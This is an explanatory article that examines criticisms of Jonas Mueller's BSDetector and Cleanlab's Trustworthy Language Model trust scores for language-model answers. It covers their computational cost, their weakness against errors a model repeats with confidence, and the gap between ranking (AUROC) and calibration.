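# Criticisms and limits of Jonas Mueller's trust scores for language-model answers

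## How is the trust score computed, and what does repeated sampling cost?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These are hard to catch because a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. One remedy is to give each answer a trust score, a number from 0 to 1 that should be lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Jonas Mueller, who co-founded the company Cleanlab in 2021 and became its chief scientist, developed such a score with Jiuhai Chen of the University of Maryland. They named their method BSDetector, after the "bad and speculative answers" it looks for. Cleanlab built a commercial product on it, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). In *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*, Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024) presented the product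 as protection against cases like that of Air Canada, which had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, announced in January that Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies data for training AI models, had bought Cleanlab. Northcutt promised to keep Cleanlab's older data-cleaning package open source but did not say what would happen to TLM.

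Critics of trust scores like these say that they take a lot of computation, that they can miss errors a model repeats with confidence, that the same score can mean different things in different settings, and that much of the evidence for TLM comes from its seller. The first complaint follows directly from how the scores are computed.

### From one answer to one number

BSDetector sends prompts to a model and compares the replies. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on models that a company offers only through a paid interface. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, expect that when a well-trained model gives a bad answer, it was probably also close to giving a different one, so sampling more answers should reveal the uncertainty. The revised version, Chen and Mueller (2024), appeared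 under the same title at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and describes the same procedure.

The method first sends the user's question to the model at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, and at 0 it picks the most likely one. The result is the reference answer, which is shown to the user and scored.

BSDetector then asks the model the same question five more times at temperature 1, with an added instruction to write a step-by-step analysis before answering. The instruction helps vary the answers without raising the temperature so far that the model produces nonsense. Chen and Mueller also tried adding invented context and asking the model to play a persona, but the step-by-step prompt worked best.

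A small classifier now reads each new answer beside the reference answer and estimates the probability *p* that the two contradict each other. Its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so it reads every pair in both orders, and the average gives a first measure of agreement:

*s*ᵢ = ½ [(1 − *p*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*′ᵢ)]

Looking for contradiction lets two differently worded answers count as agreeing. The classifier is unreliable on single-word answers, however, so Chen and Mueller add a cruder check, *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 if they do not. A weight α mixes the two:

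*o*ᵢ = α*s*ᵢ + (1 − α)*r*ᵢ

The mean of the five *o*ᵢ is the observed consistency, *O*.

The last ingredient is self-reflection certainty, *S*, the model's own verdict on its answer. A follow-up prompt shows the model the question and the reference answer and offers three choices: correct (worth 1), incorrect (0) or not sure (0.5). A second prompt asks whether the model is really sure and has it choose again. *S* is the mean of the two. Chen and Mueller settled on multiple choice because models that had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always went above 90. The trust score is then

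*C* = β*O* + (1 − β)*S*

The ACL text does not include values for the two weights, but in the 2023 version Chen and Mueller fixed α at 0.8 and β at 0.7.

Suppose a model answers "18" to an arithmetic problem. Three of the five further samples also give 18, and two give 24. The classifier returns *s* = 0.98 for each agreeing sample and 0.05 for each disagreeing one. An agreeing sample then has *o* = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.984, a disagreeing one has *o* = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the mean is *O* ≈ 0.606. If the model rates its answer as correct the first time and as not sure the second, *S* = 0.75. The trust score is 0.7 × 0.606 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.65.

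The published account of β is inconsistent. In the formula, a larger β gives more weight to the sampled answers, but both versions of the paper say that β should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-reflection. If the code follows that description rather than the formula, self-reflection carried the weight of 0.7 and the answer above would score 0.71. As printed, the formula gives sampling more weight, so five samples that all repeat the reference answer bring the score to about 0.7 before self-reflection adds anything, even if that answer is wrong.

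Chen and Mueller evaluate these scores using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, BSDetector reached 0.951. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 1 even if every correct answer scored 0.91 and every wrong one 0.90.

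### What TLM adds, and what Cleanlab has opened

TLM keeps both parts of BSDetector and adds other signals. According to Athalye and colleagues, it calls the underlying model several times to reflect on candidate answers, assess how far they agree in meaning, and compute "probabilistic measures". These measures include token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, that it generates, and a run of improbable tokens can indicate uncertainty. Cleanlab's reference documentation also lists several ways to compare answers besides the contradiction test, including word overlap, numerical representations of meaning, and a method for computer code. TLM can also generate up to 20 candidate answers, score each, and return the one with the highest score.

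That documentation lists the components of the score but gives no formula for combining them, so for most of the time TLM has existed, outsiders could inspect BSDetector but not the product. On 17 December 2025, the company created a public repository for the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025). The code differs from the published method in at least one central part. Cleanlab's *Types*, a reference page for the code, lists five similarity measures, and the paper's contradiction classifier is not among them. The default is "statement", formerly "discrepancy", which the earlier documentation describes as a model-based analysis of possible discrepancies. Cleanlab's *Config*, the companion page on settings, includes an optional score for the prompt itself, which can contribute to the final score. It lists no setting that corresponds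 to α or β, so anyone who wants the weights has to look for them in the source code.

### Eight calls for one scored answer

BSDetector calls the language model eight times instead of the usual one: once for the reference answer, five times for samples and twice for follow-up questions. The classifier that tests for contradiction is so much smaller that Chen and Mueller treat its computation as negligible. They also say that self-reflection adds little computation, but the prompts in their appendix require the model to write an explanation before choosing "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". Seven of the eight calls therefore produce reasoning, and only the reference answer can be short.

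Providers charge by the token, so scoring an answer can multiply the bill by far more than eight. If a trivia question has a 10-token answer and each explanation takes 150 tokens, the plain answer uses 10 output tokens and the scored answer uses 1,060. If the reference answer is itself 150 tokens long, the ratio is eight. The prompt also adds to the bill, because the model has to process it on every call. This matters most for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. The model then has to process a prompt of many pages eight times.

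Waiting time need not grow as fast, because the five samples depend only on the question and can be generated at the same time as the reference answer. The follow-up questions require that answer first, so a well-built system adds roughly the time needed to generate one or two explanations. This delay is tolerable when processing a batch of documents overnight, but awkward in a live conversation.

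Chen and Mueller's experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo give a rough estimate of how much the extra computation helps across four question sets: GSM8K and SVAMP (school maths), CSQA (common sense) and TriviaQA (trivia). The figures are AUROC, and the number of calls includes the reference answer.

| Question set | Self-reflection only (3 calls) | 5 samples, no step-by-step prompt (8 calls) | 5 samples, full BSDetector (8 calls) | 10 samples, full BSDetector (13 calls) |
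|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| CSQA | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| SVAMP | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 | 0.937 |
| TriviaQA | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 | 0.814 |

Going from five samples to ten adds only 0.010 on each of the maths sets and 0.033 on CSQA, and loses 0.003 on TriviaQA. Chen and Mueller write that ten samples did better on every dataset, which their own TriviaQA figure contradicts, but they sensibly stay with five. They report no test of one to four samples, so five may be more than the method needs.

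The step-by-step prompt, which makes the samples long, helps much more. On GSM8K, five short samples barely improve on self-reflection alone, while five samples with reasoning raise the AUROC by more than 0.11. Part of that gain probably comes from checking the reference answer against more accurate ones, which has little to do with measuring uncertainty. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 47% of the GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 71% when it reasoned first. If the reference answer already comes with reasoning, as it does from many newer models, the samples have less of an advantage over it. The gain could then be smaller for the same money, though Chen and Mueller did not test this.

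The BSDetector paper defends the cost directly. It claims that plain temperature sampling remains inferior to BSDetector even with twice as many outputs, and cites a table as proof. But both columns of the printed table show results for BSDetector, one with five samples and one with ten, and the five-sample column repeats the main results exactly. The claim may well be true, given how far plain sampling trails in those results (0.660 against 0.951 on GSM8K), but neither version of the paper prints the evidence for it.

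Choosing the best of several answers takes even more computation. The 2023 text gives the figure as ten times that of a single answer, in a sentence that the ACL version omits. That figure covers five candidates and five shared samples, but two follow-up questions for each candidate bring the total to twenty calls. On GSM8K, this method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 47% to 70%, but a single call with a step-by-step prompt reached 71%. On SVAMP, it reached 82%, compared with 78% for a single step-by-step answer.

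### Cleanlab's replies

Mueller has acknowledged that the method requires extra computation. The ACL paper lists the method's dependence on repeated sampling as a limitation, and the 2023 version leaves open how to reduce the computation, for instance by sampling heavily only when an answer's confidence is hard to estimate. In the post that introduced TLM, Athalye and colleagues concede that "there's no free lunch" and recommend the product for higher-stakes applications.

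The argument for paying for extra calls is strong where human checking is the main expense. Athalye and colleagues report that, to bring errors close to zero on SVAMP, a set of easy maths problems, a team using TLM with GPT-4 would have to inspect about 20% of the answers. With token probabilities, which need no extra calls, the team would have to inspect nearly 40%. TLM would therefore save almost 200 checks per 1,000 answers. If a check costs 50 cents, TLM pays for itself as long as its extra calls cost less than about ten cents an answer. These figures come from TLM's seller, but the same reasoning applies wherever people review the model's output. It doesn't apply to a live chatbot with no reviewer, where the extra calls keep customers waiting.

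For those users, Cleanlab offers quality presets that trade the reliability of the score against speed and price. Cleanlab's reference documentation gives the settings for each preset. The call counts in the last column below are inferred. They include one call for each candidate, one for each sample, and at least one self-reflection call per candidate where self-reflection is switched on. They assume that candidates share their samples, as they do in BSDetector.

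| Preset | Candidate answers | Consistency samples | Self-reflection | Minimum calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 0 | off | 1 |
| low | 1 | 4 | on | 6 |
| medium (default) | 1 | 8 | on | 10 |
| high | 4 | 8 | on | 16 |
| best | 6 | 8 | on | 20 |

The default therefore costs more than the published method, and the cheapest preset, "base", barely resembles that method. When a user asks TLM for both an answer and a score at "base", it uses no consistency samples and no self-reflection, so token probabilities are the only signal the documentation names. When a user submits an existing answer, TLM uses what Cleanlab calls a cheaper self-reflection. Users can also set the number of consistency samples to zero, which Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* suggests as one option for code and languages other than English. This avoids the cost of sampling but drops observed consistency, the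 larger part of BSDetector's formula.

Cleanlab's documentation gives two answers on whether cheaper settings make the trust scores less accurate. Its *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* tutorial on advanced usage says that "base" has the least accurate scores, but also that users can greatly cut delay and cost "without compromising results". The FAQ likewise says "without sacrificing accuracy". These statements can both be true, since a weaker score may do just as well on an easy task, and Cleanlab advises customers to run the default on a sample of their own data before reducing the settings. But customers can confirm that a cheaper setting works as well only if they know which sample answers were right, and neither page gives figures for the loss at each preset.

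It is also unclear whether the highest presets give better scores. The tutorial ranks "best" and "high" above "medium" for score quality, but the reference documentation says that these two presets can improve the answer without giving more reliable scores than "medium" or "low". The reference documentation's account is more plausible when the user wants only a score, because "best", "high" and "medium" all use eight samples. Presets also shift the range of scores somewhat, so a threshold chosen at one setting may not suit another.

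TLM Lite uses a strong model to write the answer and a cheaper one to score it, which lowers the price of most calls but not their number. In *TLM Lite*, Goh (2024) tested this with GPT-4o as the writer and GPT-4o mini as the scorer. AUROC was lower than with full TLM on four of five datasets, falling, for example, from 0.817 to 0.746 on TriviaQA and from 0.850 to 0.771 on a set of school science questions. It rose slightly on SVAMP, from 0.788 to 0.800. Goh's other test kept the 80% of answers with the highest scores. On medical diagnosis questions, 72.8% of the answers kept by TLM Lite were correct, the same share as when GPT-4o mini was simply asked to rate each answer from 1 to 5, which takes one extra call. TLM Lite beat that method on the other four datasets. The post presents TLM Lite as a saving, but its results tables cover only ranking and accuracy, not running time or cost.

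Cleanlab's remaining suggestion is to stream the answer to the user and send the score afterwards. This hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. The user may also read a wrong answer before the warning arrives, so the score can no longer be used to block it. Streaming first also weakens the score a little because, according to the FAQ, TLM uses token probabilities only when it generates the answer itself.

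### Cheaper signals

Token probabilities are the obvious alternative to repeated sampling because the model computes them anyway, so they need no additional calls. When Chen and Mueller wrote their paper, OpenAI did not supply them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was a good reason to sample instead, but that reason has since weakened. By 2024 Cleanlab was using token probabilities inside TLM and also testing TLM against them. In Cleanlab's own figures for GPT-4, the additional calls gave TLM an AUROC 0.03 to 0.11 higher than that of token probabilities across five datasets.

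The health company CVS Health maintains an open-source library of uncertainty quantification methods, some of which are intermediate options. One scorer in its *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification* guide generates a single additional response, in which the model judges its own answer, and uses token probabilities to turn that judgement into a number. Other scorers in the guide combine token probabilities with several sampled answers, five by default, so they still require repeated sampling.

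A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and uses them to estimate whether the answer is right. Running a probe adds very little computation. Training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which the providers of most commercial models don't give. BSDetector needs neither. A customer who can only send prompts and read text gets more information from the model mainly by making more calls.

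It is still hard to tell from Cleanlab's own material how much time and money those calls take in practice. The documentation lists no measured delay or price for any preset, and customers have to check their account page for prices. The opened code reports the tokens used with every result, so anyone with a few hundred questions and known answers can run "base", "low" and "medium" side by side and compare the gains in AUROC with the extra tokens for their particular use.

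## Can the score catch an error that the model repeats with confidence?

Extra calls are informative only if the answers sometimes differ. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling it repeatedly adds cost without warning the user, because agreement among samples shows that the model is stable, not that it is right. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

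Chen and Mueller acknowledged from the start that a model might keep giving the same nonsensical answer to a question it is poorly equipped to handle, and that observed consistency would then not detect the error. They address this with self-reflection, in which a follow-up question prompts the model to reason further and may expose the flaw.

### The floor under a repeated error

The published formula leaves that remedy little room. Suppose all five samples match the reference answer word for word and the classifier finds no contradiction. Observed consistency *O* is then 1, and the trust score becomes

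*C* = β + (1 − β)*S*

which cannot fall below β. With the weight of 0.7 that Chen and Mueller report using, an answer that the model repeats five times and then twice labels incorrect still scores 0.7. If the model answers "correct" and then "not sure", the score is 0.925. Compare a correct answer that only two of the five samples support. With the similarity values from the earlier worked example it scores about 0.59, even if the model endorses it twice, so it ranks below an error that the model has twice disowned.

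The lowest possible score drops to 0.56 when the samples agree in meaning but not in wording, because the exact-match check then adds nothing and *O* is about 0.8. If Chen and Mueller's code follows their description of β rather than their printed formula, an error repeated word for word could score as low as 0.3. These bounds apply to BSDetector as published. TLM adds other signals, which may give a repeated error a much lower score.

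BSDetector's sampling prompt also gives it a partial defence. The model reasons step by step in the samples but not in the reference answer, so an error is repeated only if the model makes it both with and without that reasoning. Many errors in grade-school maths would not be repeated, since reasoning first made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more accurate there. On TriviaQA the same prompt raised accuracy only from 73% to 75%. Step-by-step reasoning helps far more with arithmetic than with recalling facts, so the model is most likely to repeat a wrong answer in all five samples when the question is factual.

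### How many errors repeat

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish confabulations from other errors. A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, so that something as irrelevant as the random seed can change it. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Their method, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. It closely resembles observed consistency.

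Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors with a systematic cause, which may be common misconceptions in the training data, training that rewards misleading answers, or a fixed flaw in reasoning. They say that sampling can expose a confabulation but doesn't help with a systematic error. Semantic entropy still outperformed the other methods when they tested it on all errors together. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. They infer that confabulations made up a large share of those models' errors. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all of which are now old.

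Larger models seem to make fewer errors, but comparing repeated samples misses a larger share of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on science and trivia questions. For every wrong answer they drew 15 more samples, and they counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the original. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

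Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods distinguish each type of error from a correct answer. The figures are AUROC values, and each range covers four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
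| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| That probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was almost guaranteed to do poorly here, because an error counts as repeated when its samples agree. A method that measures only agreement must rate such an error as highly as any correct answer. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't depend on sampling, yet they still do worse on repeated errors.

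Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) address this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question from four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and, where all three were wrong, called the error repeated if at least two agreed. Keeping these groups fixed, they then scored the answers with two other measures of spread that had not been used to form the groups. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than the others in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The gap in AUROC was 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 on the circular measure. In the two models that generate text in the usual way, one token at a time, the error was repeated in 59% to 77% of the cases where all three answers were wrong. BSDetector would not necessarily miss as many, since two matching answers out of three leave some disagreement for a score to detect.

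A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs, then put them in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers were now wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those errors stayed above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of three certainty measures they tried as filters, sampling let the most errors through. Gemma 2 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

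None of these researchers tested BSDetector or TLM. BSDetector changes the prompt when it samples answers, which should catch some errors that Tan and colleagues count as repeated. This would probably help less with the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because BSDetector keeps the user's wording and only adds an instruction to reason. An error caused by that wording could appear in every sample.

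### Asking the model to check itself

When the samples agree, only self-reflection can catch the error, and whether it does depends on why the model is wrong. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain its answer is. A follow-up question may bring out knowledge that the first answer didn't use. But if the model never learned the fact, or learned it wrongly, it can only check the error against the same faulty memory.

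Chen and Mueller's own results are consistent with this. Used alone, self-reflection ranked answers fairly well in maths, where the model can redo the sum, but did worse on trivia and barely beat guessing on common sense. They recommend self-reflection for catching repeated errors but report no figure for those errors alone. The nearest evidence is from Tan and colleagues, who found a range of 0.53 to 0.75 for asking the model whether its answer is true. Their method takes the probability of "true" immediately, without any written analysis, so BSDetector's longer follow-up questions might do better.

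Newer models might also judge their own answers better. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that self-judgment seemed to improve with model size, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have improved it further. Tan, Simhi and Darshan and their colleagues tested no reasoning models. But if a model has already checked its answer and kept it, a second check may add little.

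One of Cleanlab's figures gives indirect evidence on whether reasoning models repeat their errors. Athalye and colleagues report that TLM cut the errors of OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 20% by choosing among several candidate answers. Choosing can help only where at least one candidate is right, so on the question set with that result, at least a fifth of the model's errors were ones it did not make every time. How many of the remaining errors it would have repeated is unknown.

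Cleanlab's advanced tutorial includes an example of self-judgment in which the prompt is a request for the ISBN, the 13-digit number that identifies a book, of *Katabasis* by R.F. Kuang. The model answers 9780593539789, and TLM scores the answer at 0.41. According to TLM's explanation, *Katabasis* does not appear to be a known book by Kuang, and the number belongs to her novel *Yellowface*.

The low score is right, as a calculation by hand shows. The thirteenth digit of an ISBN is a check digit. When the first twelve digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and the results are added up, the thirteenth must bring the total to a multiple of ten. Here the total is 149, so the last digit should be 1, not 9, and the number is not a valid ISBN for *Yellowface* or any other book. The model's verdict was therefore correct but rested partly on a false claim, and the model missed the one check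 that would have settled the matter. Its uncertainty about whether the book exists is also weak evidence, because it may be just as uncertain about any title published after its training data ends. A correct ISBN for a new book could get a lower score for the same reason.

Cleanlab advises users to treat an odd explanation as strong evidence against trusting the model on that question. This is somewhat reasonable, since muddled reasoning is a bad sign. But if a sensible explanation and a muddled one both support a low score, the user can't tell from either whether the score is right. The example is also weak evidence about repeated errors, because a made-up 13-digit number will probably change from one sample to the next, and observed consistency detects such changes.

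### Does TLM measure what the model does not know?

Cleanlab makes a bolder claim for TLM, that it measures two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, which may be vague or have several good answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Athalye and colleagues write that token probabilities and self-evaluation capture only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas TLM "additionally quantifies epistemic uncertainty", which they also call "unknown unknowns".

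If TLM does this reliably, it answers the whole objection, because a confident repeated error is often a gap that the model's output doesn't reveal. But it is hard to see how TLM would measure such gaps. Athalye and colleagues class self-evaluation and token probabilities as aleatoric when a rival method uses them, which leaves only agreement between answers among the signals they name for TLM. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) classes agreement among one model's samples as aleatoric too. It treats epistemic uncertainty as doubt about whether this was the right model to ask, and estimates it by consulting other models.

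TLM may also use another signal. Cleanlab's tutorial says a score can be low because the prompt or response is atypical of the model's training data. The companies behind the best-known models keep that data private, so TLM would have to infer what is atypical from something else, and the tutorial does not explain how.

The dispute is partly about wording. A model that lacks knowledge often guesses, and its guesses vary between samples, so sampling reveals some gaps in knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to missing knowledge, though they decline to separate the two sources of uncertainty. Cleanlab's claim is reasonable if it means only that sampling reveals some gaps. It needs separate evidence for the gaps that matter here, which are those that produce a single confident answer.

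Hamidieh and colleagues show what such evidence could look like. They measure aleatoric uncertainty as one minus the average similarity among a model's own answers, and total uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. The difference is their epistemic term:

epistemic = total − aleatoric

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times in the same words, its aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and the epistemic term depends entirely on how much the other models disagree with it. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled answers from ten tasks and kept the 5% with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty. Among these, the epistemic term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

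Cleanlab could run a similar test on TLM by reporting the AUROC for only the questions on which every sample agrees. A value well above 0.5, and above that of self-evaluation on the same questions, would support the claim. Athalye and colleagues' published comparison covers all errors together, so TLM's better result could come entirely from arbitrary errors.

### A second model

Cleanlab's FAQ recommends a more powerful model to users who want better scores, and TLM can score answers from any source. A user can therefore use one company's model to write the answer and another's to score it. The score then depends on the scoring model, so an error that the first model repeats should score low whenever the scoring model would have answered differently.

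Tan and colleagues found that a second model often doesn't repeat such an error. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was stuck on a wrong answer, the much larger Llama 3.1-70B gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. The second-model probe in their table uses this difference, and it worked best with a larger model from a different developer. The probe needs access to the internals of both models, whereas the method of Hamidieh and colleagues needs only text. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding their epistemic term raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their method doesn't have to use more model calls, since in their main experiments two answers from each of five small models did better than ten from one.

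A second model cannot catch an error that both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Agreement on wrong answers was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

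These numbers conflict less with the 9.6% than they seem to. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen was stuck, including those that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from. A second model helps mainly because it often has the right answer. It helps much less on questions that both models get wrong, and those questions will make up more of the remaining errors if strong models continue to converge.

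The choice of scorer matters for the same reason. In the tutorial's example of TLM Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the answer and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano scores it. This saves money but is a poor defence against repeated errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, and that a model used as a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks right answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Goh found that TLM Lite usually ranked answers less well than full TLM, which is consistent with this.

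### The source documents

Cleanlab also tells customers who use retrieval-augmented generation to give TLM the same documents that their model receives. For many repeated errors, this is the most promising of the replies, because the scoring model can compare the answer with a text instead of its memory. If the model has learned an old refund policy but the prompt contains the current one, the samples and the self-reflection may both correct the error. This fits the Colombian-law benchmark's conclusion that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding in sources, not from consensus.

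Documents help only if they contain the answer and the model reads them correctly. When the search fetches the wrong page, the model relies on memory and the old error can return. Retrieval can also make answers less consistent, as Ganesh and Shokri found, which could lower the scores of correct ones. An error in the document itself, such as an outdated refund policy, is worse because every sample may repeat it and self-reflection may confirm it against the same page. BSDetector's formula would then give the wrong answer a score close to 1.

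## Does a score of 0.9 mean the same thing in every setting?

Cleanlab suggests that a customer-service chatbot answer only when TLM's score is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Whoever sets that threshold has to know how often the answers above it are wrong. Suppose that 5% of answers scoring 0.9 are wrong when customers ask about deliveries, but 30% are wrong when they ask about refunds. The same threshold would then let through a larger share of wrong answers about refunds than about deliveries.

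### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right:

P(correct | *C* = *c*) = *c*

If a trust score is read as the probability that an answer is correct, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 should be correct. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If Cleanlab halved every trust score, AUROC would not change, but answers that are right 90% of the time would score 0.45 instead of 0.9.

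A single threshold can fail on two topics even when the scores rank answers perfectly within each. If correct answers about deliveries score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, while correct answers about refunds score 0.75 and wrong ones 0.65, AUROC is 1 on each topic. But a threshold of 0.8 accepts every answer about deliveries, including the wrong ones, and rejects every answer about refunds, including the correct ones.

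Calibration alone isn't enough either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Such a score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

BSDetector averages agreement and self-assessment with fixed weights, and no step calibrates the resulting score against how often the model is right. Chen and Mueller head their main results "Calibration of uncertainty estimates" and conclude that the scores align well with accuracy, but the only measure they report there is AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A chatbot example in their appendix prints the scores as percentages, such as 93.44%, which could lead people to read them as probabilities. In the launch post for TLM, Athalye and colleagues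 similarly promise "better-calibrated" scores, but the results in the main text are AUROC and the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, which also depends only on ranking.

In an example from Cleanlab's advanced tutorial, TLM scores nine sums, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 9. All are answered correctly, and the scores run from 0.960 to 0.984, with the lowest for 1 + 1 = 2. If 0.960 were the probability that an answer is correct, one such answer in 25 would be wrong. The scores are plainly not error rates, though they would pass any sensible threshold, and nine sums are too few to show much about TLM's calibration in general.

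Some users need only the ranking. A team that processes documents overnight can sort them by score and check the lowest fifth. A live chatbot needs a threshold because it has to assess each answer as it comes.

### When errors are rare

The same score can also mean different things on two tasks if the model is better at one of them, even if the detector works equally well on both. For example, a detector might check 1,000 answers, catching 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 10% of the correct ones.

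| | 30% of answers wrong | 3% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 300 | 24 of 30 |
| Correct answers flagged | 70 of 700 | 97 of 970 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 77% | 20% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 0.7% |

With rare errors, four out of five flags are false alarms, and a reviewer may stop taking them seriously. The answers that pass, however, are much safer. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

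odds(correct | score) = [P(score | correct) / P(score | wrong)] × odds(correct)

The bracket compares how scores are distributed among correct and wrong answers, and AUROC depends only on those distributions. The last factor, the model's accuracy on the task, varies a great deal. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 94.6% of the school science questions in ARC but only 46.5% of the maths problems in GSM8K. If a score near 0.9 were three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones on both sets, an answer with that score would have a 98% chance of being right on ARC and a 72% chance on GSM8K.

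### How well the ranking transfers

The detector works better in some settings than in others. In Cleanlab's own tests, TLM's AUROC with GPT-4 ranged from 0.711 to 0.994. The performance of BSDetector's components varies too. Chen and Mueller tried four ways of measuring whether a sampled answer agrees with the reference answer, and compared them by AUROC.

| Measure of agreement | GSM8K | SVAMP | CSQA | TriviaQA |
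|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.650 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.849 | 0.642 |
| Contradiction classifier alone | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.727 | 0.794 |
| Classifier plus exact match (BSDetector) | 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.817 |

Embeddings represent meaning as numbers, and word overlap is the share of words that two answers have in common. Chen and Mueller say the table shows that their measure is essential. That holds for three of the four sets, but on the common-sense questions of CSQA both cruder measures beat it by at least 0.08. CSQA is multiple choice, and the classifier handles such short answers poorly. Word overlap would be a poor general replacement, since it drops to 0.650 on trivia. TLM has separate task settings for classification and code, and it lets users change the similarity measure, which is helpful if they have graded answers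 for comparing the options.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), two researchers at CVS Health, ran the fullest outside test of BSDetector's parts in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, but they did not test the combined BSDetector score. In an early version of the study, they took 1,000 questions from each of six sets, drew 15 further answers per question from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and compared a range of scores. Semantic entropy and consistency measured by contradiction ranked near the top, but the rankings changed from one set to the next. For example, the lowest token probability in an answer did very well on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, but poorly on GSM8K.

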